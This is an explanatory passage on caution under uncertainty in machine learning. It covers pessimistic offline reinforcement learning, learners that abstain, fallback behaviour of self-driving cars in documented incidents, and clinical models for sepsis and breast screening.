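In 2020, CQL did much better than earlier offline methods when trained on records that mixed good and bad behaviour. The D4RL benchmark, a collection of simulated robot tasks, gives a random policy a score of 0 and an expert 100. On records of a two-legged walker that came partly from an expert and partly from random actions, CQL scored 91.1, while the best earlier offline method scored 2.7. On records from a single policy of medium skill, CQL scored 79.2, slightly below an older method's 81.3.

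Other methods have since outperformed CQL. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 61.6 for CQL and 83.6 for the best pessimistic method across twelve D4RL datasets of simulated movement.

### Learning from records without a penalty

Ni and colleagues question whether a penalty is necessary. Their system, Neubay, trains 100 models of the environment on the same records. The models make similar predictions where there is plenty of data and different predictions elsewhere. Neubay then trains a policy with memory to do well on average across the models, so when deployed, the policy can use its first few steps to identify which model fits.

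Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two slot machines. The records cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A pessimist that penalizes uncertainty heavily enough plays the first machine forever. Their policy tries the second machine briefly and then keeps to the better one. Suppose it makes 10 test plays out of 100. It wins about 90 times if the second machine pays out 90% of the time, and about 46 times if it pays out 10% of the time. The pessimist wins about 50 times in either case.

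On the twelve D4RL datasets, Neubay averaged 80.1, close to the score of the best pessimistic method. It did relatively well on records of poor behaviour, where it was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets. On records covering a narrow range of behaviour, it was among the best on 3 of 15. In maze tasks it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that also learns a model of the environment.

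Adding a small penalty to Neubay made almost no difference to its D4RL average, and a large one lowered it to 57.4. But on one dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. No single amount of pessimism suits every dataset, and the right amount is hard to find. Ni and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing some settings by trying the policies in the real test environment, which a developer of a medical system couldn't safely do.

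Neubay also trains on imagined sequences of events and, as a form of caution, ends a sequence when the predictions of the 100 models differ more than they ever do on the recorded data. Normalisation, which keeps numbers inside a network within a limited range, helps keep these sequences realistic. *A Tutorial* (2025) lists a similar technique among possible substitutes for pessimism.

How a penalty varies between actions can matter more than its size. Lowering the value of every action by the same amount doesn't change which one is highest, but recorded data usually produce an uneven penalty. If drivers recorded many left-hand bends and few right-hand ones, a pessimistic policy may be needlessly cautious on right-hand bends.

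Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, study equivalent situations, such as rotated copies of one another. They prove that if the penalty treats equivalent situations alike and leaves the best action clearly ahead, a policy can perform perfectly in new versions of its task, however large the penalty is. A much milder penalty that treats them differently can lead to arbitrarily worse performance. The proofs assume infinitely wide networks, but a test with ordinary networks gave consistent results. A simulated arm learned to reach a target from four positions around a circle and then had to reach it from other angles. Its score stayed close to the best possible under an even penalty, even one about ten times that score, but fell as an uneven penalty grew. For policies learned from records, the best remedy was to train the policy to act the same way on rotated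 copies of each situation.

### The case for optimism

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) challenge the idea that pessimism is the right way to use fixed data. They study rules that compare each option's average plus α/√n, where n is the number of observations of that option. A rule is pessimistic if α is negative, optimistic if α is positive, and a plain comparison of averages if α is zero.

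The usual worst-case standard judges a rule by its largest expected loss over all possible problems. Xiao and colleagues prove that, by this standard, all three kinds of rule come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result. In the worst problems, the loss depends on the option with the fewest trials, and no rule can make up for the missing data. They also prove that any reasonable rule does far worse on some problem than another reasonable rule would.

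Pessimism does well when the well-tested options include a good one, whereas optimism needs all the bad options to be well tested so that it can avoid them, which is much rarer. If five of ten options, chosen at random, are thoroughly tested, pessimism has the better guarantee unless those five are the five worst, a 1 in 252 chance. With two options, one of them well tested, neither rule has an advantage. In simulations with many options, pessimism was the best rule on nearly all problems.

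Xiao and colleagues found a standard by which pessimism does better than the alternatives. It measures each loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value from the data. This gives the most weight to problems where the data are informative about the best option. That priority is sensible when the data come from skilled people but questionable when they come from random behaviour.

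The worst-case result also has little bearing on physical danger, because it assumes that every option's true average lies between 0 and 1, so wrongly choosing an option and wrongly avoiding one can each lose at most 1. If an untested action could kill someone and a missed opportunity wastes a few minutes, the first mistake is far worse than the second, and the case for pessimism is much stronger than the worst-case result implies.

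A different objection applies when the system can collect more data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes optimism as the standard strategy in that setting, because it leads the system to where it will learn something. Suppose option B really yields 0.3 points on average and its first two trials were lucky. The optimist in the earlier example gives up on B after about 14 more trials, losing about 4 points compared with A. If B really yields 0.9, the pessimist stays with A and loses an average of 0.3 points per decision, or 300 over the next 1,000. The pessimist also never learns that it is losing points, just as the lender never learns that self-employed applicants would have repaid.

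### Learners that admit ignorance

Both an optimist and a pessimist fill a gap in their knowledge with an assumption. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, separate the admission of a gap from the decision about what to do next. In their framework, known as KWIK, inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. The learner either predicts or answers "I don't know", after which it sees the true answer, possibly with some noise. It must satisfy two conditions:

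- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes is within ε of the truth.
- The number of "I don't know" answers stays below a fixed limit, however long the sequence is.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) points out that, in terms of Chow's rule, an error has an infinite penalty and an abstention has a finite one.

Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses among three routes. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three features, and the agent knows the features but not the weights. It takes the middle route first, at a cost of 13. Many sets of weights fit that observation. An agent that guesses one natural set estimates a cost of 14 for each of the other routes, so it keeps taking the middle route forever, even though the top route costs 12.

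A KWIK learner calculates which costs follow from its data. It can prove that the bottom route costs 14 by subtracting one known cost from another. It can't determine the cost of the top route, because one of that route's features has never appeared by itself, so it outputs "I don't know". Li and colleagues have the agent assume for now that the unknown feature costs nothing, so it tries the top route and finds the best route on its second trip. With d features, such an agent takes a suboptimal route at most d times.

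The simplest KWIK learner answers only when all the rules that fit the data so far agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and then sees the correct answer, which eliminates at least one rule, so it says this fewer times than there are possible rules. Suppose one of a bar's 20 regulars starts a fight whenever present, unless one particular other regular is there too, and the owner doesn't know who the two are. There are 380 possible pairs, so an owner who learns this way says "I don't know" at most 379 times and otherwise predicts correctly, even though the regulars can form over a million groups.

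Noise increases the number of times a learner may have to say "I don't know". To estimate a coin's probability of heads to within 5 percentage points with 95% certainty, the learner may have to say it 738 times. For a linear function of d features, the limit on these answers rises from d without noise to roughly d³/ε⁴ with it, where ε is the allowed prediction error.

For some simple classes of problem, a learner that must admit ignorance rather than risk a mistake can have to do so a huge number of times. Suppose a machine runs exactly when certain of its 40 switches are on, and the learner doesn't know which ones matter. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "won't run" whenever it is unsure. Each time the machine runs anyway, the learner discovers that at least one more switch is irrelevant, so it makes at most 41 mistakes.

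A learner that is not allowed to be wrong can't guess. If we group the switches into 20 pairs, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, settings with exactly one switch on in each pair. For any one of these settings, the machine might need exactly the switches that are on, in which case it runs on that setting and none of the others. However many of these settings the learner has seen fail, it can't be certain that the next one will fail too, so it may have to say "I don't know" about a million times.

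Allowing a few mistakes makes the problem easier, and *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) studies this trade-off. But this helps little where one mistake is fatal. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an article on a site about AI alignment, recommends predictors that flag their own unreliable predictions for such settings. It also acknowledges that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of candidate rules or a linear predictor. Large neural networks are far more complicated than either.

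The framework also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. If it isn't, all the remaining rules can give the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues left this as an open problem. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) deals with data that no candidate fits, but drops the requirement that the learner eventually stop abstaining.

### Trying the unknown or avoiding it

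The agent on the three routes could have admitted the same ignorance but assumed that the unknown feature carried a large penalty, and so stayed on the middle route. Whether an agent that admits ignorance should explore or keep to what it knows depends mostly on whether it can recover from a bad result.

Suppose a commuter with 1,000 trips ahead notices an unfamiliar road. There is a 10% chance that it saves 2 minutes per trip, and otherwise trying it wastes 10 minutes once. The expected gain is about 200 minutes and the expected loss is 9 minutes, so the commuter should try it. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the road has collapsed and the driver will be killed, few people would take the risk to save about three hours. The travel time is as uncertain as before, but the worst outcome now also rules out every later trip.

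The value of exploring also depends on how many future decisions the result could inform. The commuter has nothing to gain from exploring on the last day before moving house. A company with thousands of drivers could gain far more from one test than any single driver could.

A predictor that abstains can still learn if someone else can supply the answer. A KWIK learner improves because it sees the right answer each time it says "I don't know", much as an agent in the mentor model learns from the mentor's answers. Li and colleagues contrast this with apple tasting, where the learner gets feedback after only one of its two answers. It finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. The lender is in the same position, so it learns nothing if it says "I don't know" and then rejects the application.

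A lender can afford to approve a few applicants it would normally reject to learn how many default. If it has rejected 10,000 self-employed applicants and approves a random 2% of them, it makes 200 loans. If the true default rate is 10%, about 20 borrowers will default, and the lender's estimate of the rate will usually be within about 4 percentage points of the truth. That is accurate enough to rule out the model's assumed rate of 30%, and the lender can recover from 20 bad loans.

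## Caution in self-driving

A self-driving car at 40 mph travels 18 metres every second, so it can't set aside a difficult case the way a lender can set aside an unclear application. Caution helps only if the car has a safe alternative to driving on (premise 6). Incidents from 2018 to 2026 suggest that stopping is usually safe on a quiet street, but stopping elsewhere has blocked emergency crews. In one case, a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe injured someone.

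### How a driverless car falls back

A self-driving car can't simply withhold an answer, because it keeps moving until something stops it. When it cannot or should not continue its trip, its fallback is to manoeuvre into a stable state, normally a standstill. Engineers call this state a minimal risk condition. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) records the addition of the term to the state's rules for driverless cars.

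The mildest response to uncertainty is to slow down, which gives the software more time to identify an object and shortens the car's braking distance. A car braking hard needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 mph, but only about 6 metres from 20 mph. The car can also pull over to the kerb or the hard shoulder, or stop in its lane with its hazard lights on.

A self-driving car can also request help from a person. A remote driver steers the car from a distance, while a remote assistant answers a question or suggests a route and leaves the driving to the software. Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) set requirements for both jobs.

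Chow's rule gives abstaining a fixed penalty, c, but for a self-driving car the penalty depends on where the car is. Suppose that driving past an unidentified shape has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious crash, while stopping has a 1 in a million chance on a quiet street and a 1 in 1,000 chance in the fast lane of a motorway. The car should then stop on the street but keep moving on the motorway, preferably more slowly.

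### Planning for the worst plausible model

A car that keeps moving can still choose its path cautiously. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, proposed a way to do this with recordings of expert driving:

1. Draw several random samples from the recordings and train one network on each. Given a scene, each network estimates how likely an expert would be to follow any particular path.
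2. Score each possible path with every network, and add a term for how close the path ends to the destination.
3. Keep only the lowest score for each path, and choose the path whose lowest score is highest.

The networks tend to agree in scenes like those in the recordings and to disagree elsewhere. In this invented example, three networks score three paths out of 10 in an unfamiliar scene:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest | Average | Highest |
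|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 | 9 |
| Go straight on | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 8 |
| Slow down and keep right | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.7 | 6 |

A planner that used only network 1 would swerve left, and one that used only network 2 would go straight. The worst-case planner slows down and keeps right, the only path that no network scores as unlike an expert's. An optimistic planner, which uses the highest score, swerves left.

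To test the idea, Filos and colleagues trained planners on recordings from one town in a driving simulator, then ran them in places with features the town lacked. The table shows the share of trips each planner completed without an accident or traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Highest score (optimistic) | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
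| Average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Lowest score (worst case) | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

Using several networks clearly helped, but the more pessimistic choice of using the lowest score instead of the average made little difference, given that each figure comes from only 40 to 70 trips. The results for violations and accidents per kilometre were less clear. On unusual turns, the average-score planner had a higher rate than the single network, though both rates are very uncertain.

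Even the worst-case planner failed on 58% of the roundabout trips. It chooses the path with the best worst-case score across its networks, but if none of them has learned to drive round a roundabout, that path may still be bad. The scores also measure how closely a path resembles an expert's driving, so a dangerous path will score well if all the networks wrongly rate it as normal.

Disagreement between the networks, measured as the variance of their scores, helped to predict crashes, whereas a single network's own score did not. Filos and colleagues found this by collecting, for each method, 50 scenes that led to a crash and measuring the uncertainty four seconds beforehand. In a second version of the planner, an expert decides what to do when the variance is too high, and the planner trains on that decision. Its success rate rose with the number of expert decisions, although it can forget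 older skills as it learns new ones. The 2026 stopping rule of Goel, Pei and Wang similarly relies on disagreement, but it hands over control instead of searching for a path that is acceptable under all the models.

### Too little caution

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to a summary by Smart Cities Dive, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at roughly 40 mph, so it was then about 100 metres away from her, more than four times the distance it needed to stop.

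The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its label for her kept changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software treated her as a new object each time the label changed and lost the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Whenever it classified her as unknown, it treated her as stationary.

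The software made that optimistic assumption when its classification was least certain. A label that keeps changing is a sign of uncertainty, and a pessimistic planner would have allowed for the object being a person about to step into the lane. Slowing down then would have delayed the car by a few seconds.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before braking. Uber's engineers had added this delay, called action suppression, to prevent needless extreme manoeuvres. If the car was travelling at 40 mph, braking hard at once would have cut its speed at impact to about 10 mph. Braking hard after the delay would have cut it only to about 37 mph.

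The designers let the software postpone braking for that second only because they relied on the person in the driver's seat to take over. That person had been looking at a phone, which the board gave as the probable cause of the crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

More recent cases come mostly from Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The report lists six events in April 2026 in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

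Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together. The software failed to recognise the work zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second cause was misplaced caution. A planner trying to keep clear of a lorry that has braked suddenly may rate an empty lane behind a row of cones as the safest place to go.

The remedy ranked work zones above other freeway hazards and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. This rule is conservative because it applies before the software is sure. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's next recall notice listed eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins,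 2026) reports that the last three came days after a software update intended to keep the cars away from such lanes. Nobody was hurt in any of the eleven incidents. The rule doesn't help when the software fails to detect a possible work zone, which is the difficulty that premise 3 describes.

On 6 November, another Waymo car tried to overtake during a traffic break, in which police cars zigzag across a freeway with their lights on to slow everyone behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes first encountering a traffic break as a confused newcomer to California and slowing down to stay behind the police. Hogan didn't know the rule either, but chose an action that would be safe under almost any rule.

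Slowing down is sometimes not enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane on faster roads. The problem was how the software responded to a hazard it had detected.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but moved again while its red lights were still flashing. The report also mentions features that prevent the cars from holding up priority vehicles, so a fix for too much caution may have contributed to the fault. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations regulators were examining in November 2026 happened after that update.

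The same article covers a recall over junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been following an officer's signals and something then briefly hid the officer from view. A car that loses sight of the officer should be more cautious about moving, because only the officer knows whose turn it is.

### Too much caution

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped in front of junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others that stopped in the middle of the junction, where drivers had to swerve round them. Waymo suspended its service.

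Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the outage also caused a surge of requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting in the road.

A backlog can build quickly. Suppose ten assistants each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. At 300 requests an hour, hardly any car waits. If an outage triples that to 900, the backlog after an hour is 300 requests, and a new request waits half an hour. Doubling the staff would solve this problem, but the extra assistants would have little to do on any other day.

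The mathematical models of asking for help assume one agent and a mentor who always answers in time. A fleet that runs the same software doesn't fit these models, because an event that confuses one car confuses hundreds at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who deals with each car separately may tell one to go before the one blocking it has moved.

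The cars could evidently cross dark traffic signals, so many of the requests were probably unnecessary. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross more decisively. This reduces the assistants' workload, but it also removes a check from some crossings where it might have mattered.

Self-driving cars also get stuck on ordinary days. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a driver who spent about 50 minutes and ten green lights behind two stationary Waymo cars in May 2026 before calling the police. Such reports don't prove that the software was too cautious, because a fault can also stop a car.

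A stopped self-driving car does more harm when it blocks an ambulance crew. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation in which city leaders in Austin described Waymo cars obstructing the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. San Francisco officials told CNN that police often have to deal with stalled robotaxis. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

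California's 2026 rules regulate the quality of the fallback. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that a company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. Neither rule helps if the car cannot move when told to.

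### A fallback that caused the injury

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over, so the car moved off with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. The following month, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a collision.

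Designers include pulling over as a fallback because it is normally safer than stopping in a lane. In this case it caused the second set of injuries, which staying still would have prevented. The software selected the fallback using the same perception system that had just interpreted the collision incorrectly. A fallback is also a policy, and it runs mainly in situations that are rare in the training data, so testing it in those situations is at least as important as testing ordinary driving.

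### Crash rates

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a September 2026 figure that Rivers also quotes. The company has an interest in the result, but an outside party, the insurer Swiss Re, worked with Waymo employees on an earlier comparison in 2024. Over 25.3 million miles, they found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

Differences this large are hard to dismiss, and they are evidence against the idea that the cars generally drive too boldly. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from caution under uncertainty, because replacing human drivers also removes the risks of drunkenness, fatigue and phone use at the wheel.

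An average can also hide poor performance in unfamiliar situations, because these are rare. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, two of them in work zones. A fleet with five crashes over the same distance would have 95% fewer. But if two of those five were in work zones, the fleet would be about 97% safer than human drivers elsewhere and no safer in work zones.

Crash rates also leave out most of the incidents described above. The eleven entries into closed lanes in the autumn of 2026 caused no collisions, and an ambulance that arrives late because a robotaxi is in the way doesn't count as a robotaxi crash. A company that judged its software only by crashes could improve its figures by having its cars stop more often, even if the stops caused problems for other road users. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's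 *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry covering about 3,000 cars, which was still under way.

### Stopping as a default

Nobody has published a count of how often driverless cars stop out of caution and how often that goes wrong. Journalists report the failures more than the uneventful stops, such as a car waiting ten seconds for a cardboard box to blow away. The reported incidents therefore show how stopping can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

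On this evidence, stopping is a sensible default at low speed on a street where others can get past, but a bad one in the middle of a junction or on the route to an emergency. A car may not be able to tell when it is in one of these places. The harm can also grow with the length of the stop, from a nuisance after ten seconds at a dark traffic light to a district at a standstill after half an hour. A car that decides to stop therefore needs a plan for ending the stop if no remote assistant answers.

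Abstaining before a trip begins is often safer than abstaining during it, because a car that never joins the freeway doesn't have to find a safe place to stop on it. California's DMV imposed this kind of abstention on Waymo when it barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. This was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Abstaining this way reduces coverage, since passengers get slower journeys or none, even for the great majority of freeway trips that would have gone well.

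The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the faults, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo is therefore in a similar position to the lender who rejects every self-employed applicant, because cars that stay off freeways don't encounter the closed lanes there. Unlike the lender, Waymo has another way to collect data. The restriction covers driverless vehicles, so the company could presumably still send out cars with a human at the wheel and record what the software would have done at each row of cones.

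## Caution in healthcare

A scan can usually wait a few hours for a radiologist, so a model can abstain more easily in a clinic than on a motorway. Trials in breast screening suggest that a model can save radiologists a large share of their work without missing more cancers. But referral to radiologists did not improve the best models for tuberculosis screening, and patients in Thailand had to make extra journeys because of a cautious eye-screening model.

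### New scanners, habits and diseases

A change of scanner can change a model's results even when the manufacturer stays the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography model on images of 115,973 women from five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The model recommended recalling 6.3% of women for further tests when the images came from an older Hologic scanner, and 10.9% when they came from a newer one.

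The team then ran the model in the background at 12 London sites in 2023, with a threshold based on data from 2016. It recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team made the threshold stricter, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

The model ranked the images about as well in 2023 as in the older data, with an AUROC of 0.98 both times, so the problem was mainly that the threshold no longer fitted. Excess recalls show up within weeks, but missed cancers take much longer to notice because a service that screens 300 women a week finds only two or three cancers among them.

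Image-processing settings also vary between machines, so Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) surveyed them across the United Kingdom in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*. One Scottish service avoided the problem during a trial by postponing all changes to its machines, but no hospital can do that for long.

Staff can cause a shift too. If doctors start ordering a blood test earlier, a model that treats a test order as a sign of illness will give the same patient a different score. A new disease can change both the inputs and what they mean, as COVID-19 did for the forecasts of hospital occupancy described earlier.

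### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing and well below the figure Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) reports that, in earlier research on admitted patients, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the usual alert threshold, and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, 1,000 stays would include 70 patients with sepsis.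 The model would flag about 190 patients, including 23 of those 70, and miss the other 47.

The disagreement with Epic was partly about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher explains that Epic defined it by billing codes, which don't show precisely when the illness began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on these orders can score well without giving a useful warning.

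Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

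| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

At these thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not at the other three. Each hospital therefore has to find its own threshold, even after training the model on its own patients.

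The last row of the table shows the effect of a form of abstention. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis by then. The 60% target leaves them out, so the model caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there. Ignoring unreliable scores is sensible, but it left those patients entirely dependent on staff to notice the illness.

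The new version still produces many false alarms. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicts sepsis within 12 hours. The alerts are worthwhile if an early warning is worth more than about 35 times the trouble of checking an alert. That seems likely for an illness that killed 7% to 13% of affected patients in hospital at these sites, but the calculation assumes that nurses check the thirty-fifth alert as carefully as the first. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts, but most of the rest would still be false. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

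### Choosing between the model and the radiologist

The penalty for referring a case to a doctor depends on how often the doctor is wrong about that kind of case. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built a system called CoDoC that takes this into account. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each of a set of past cases. It uses these to estimate whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right at each possible score.

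Suppose that among cases with a score of 0.4, the model was right 60% of the time and clinicians 75%. CoDoC would refer these cases to clinicians. If at a score of 0.5 the model was right 52% of the time and clinicians 50%, CoDoC would leave those cases to the model, even though the model is less certain about them. Few past cases have exactly the same score, so CoDoC also uses cases with similar scores. Its designers can choose how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm.

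Researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. In normal practice, two people read each image, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. CoDoC either accepted the AI model's answer or used the final result of that process.

| | Normal practice | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings per woman | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 48 | 41 |
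| Cancers missed | 32.4% | 31.7% |

The share of missed cancers is high because it includes cancers diagnosed up to three years later. CoDoC cut the work by two thirds and missed practically the same number of the 414 cancers (about three fewer).

Referral was less useful for tuberculosis. The team applied CoDoC to five commercial models used to decide from chest X-rays who needs a laboratory test. It reduced false alarms for three of the models but did not help the best two. Even when the team let CoDoC choose its rule using the test answers, it had almost no room to improve on those two. Both were better than the radiologists overall, and their confidence did not identify the cases where the radiologists would have done better. Premise 6 therefore fails for such models if the fallback is an ordinary reading by a radiologist.

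The breast-screening system also worked at an American clinic whose patients were not in the diagnostic model's training data. It matched the radiologists' detection rate while recalling 96 women per 1,000 instead of 127, and it required less than half the readings. But CoDoC first had to be trained on the clinic's own cases, which in the main test numbered 8,783, including 139 with cancer. A hospital facing a new disease would have no such records.

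Withholding a model's least confident predictions can exclude many of the patients who most need a risk estimate. Fisch and colleagues found this when they tested a lung-cancer model on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. Most of the confident predictions were for low-risk patients, while the withheld cases included a disproportionate number of patients who later developed cancer. Withholding predictions helps direct attention to these patients if a radiologist studies their scans closely, but does harm if the risk figure is simply missing from the report. The team's alternative, which withholds a figure only when it is likely to be miscalibrated, excluded relatively fewer of the patients who later developed cancer.

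### One radiologist or two

The best evidence on sharing work between models and clinicians comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading of their mammograms or to screening with a model. The model's output determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the model also marked suspicious areas. In an interim analysis, the reading workload was 44% lower in the group screened with the model.

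*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many cancers the screening missed, measured by interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the group screened with the model and 1.76 in the other group. Screening with the model caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the other group, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

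The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. But a radiologist read every mammogram, so the result supports dropping the second reading for clear cases, not letting the model rule out cancer by itself. The marks on suspicious areas may also explain part of the improvement.

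de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared 17 ways of using another model on 10,889 women in Scotland. In their main design, the model replaces the second reader when it agrees with the first that a woman is clear. If the normal process clears a woman but the model flags her, radiologists look again. These second looks took place during the study and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found normally. The team worked out the savings afterwards by simulation.

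Kelly and colleagues simulated a simpler design, in which Google's model always replaces the second reader if it can process the images.

| Design | Change in reading work | Effect on cancers |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | −44% | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women instead of 1.76 |
| Scotland, main design | up to −31% | 11 more found, none lost |
| Scotland, largest saving | −44% | 1 of 106 lost |
| Google's model as second reader | −32% | 231 more found, 40 lost |

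The savings in the last three rows are estimates that assume people would read just as well under the new arrangement. The Scottish figures also omit 1,260 examinations, 10.4% of those sent to the model, because these fell outside its permitted use. They still need two human readers, and counting them reduces the saving in the main design from 31% to about 28%.

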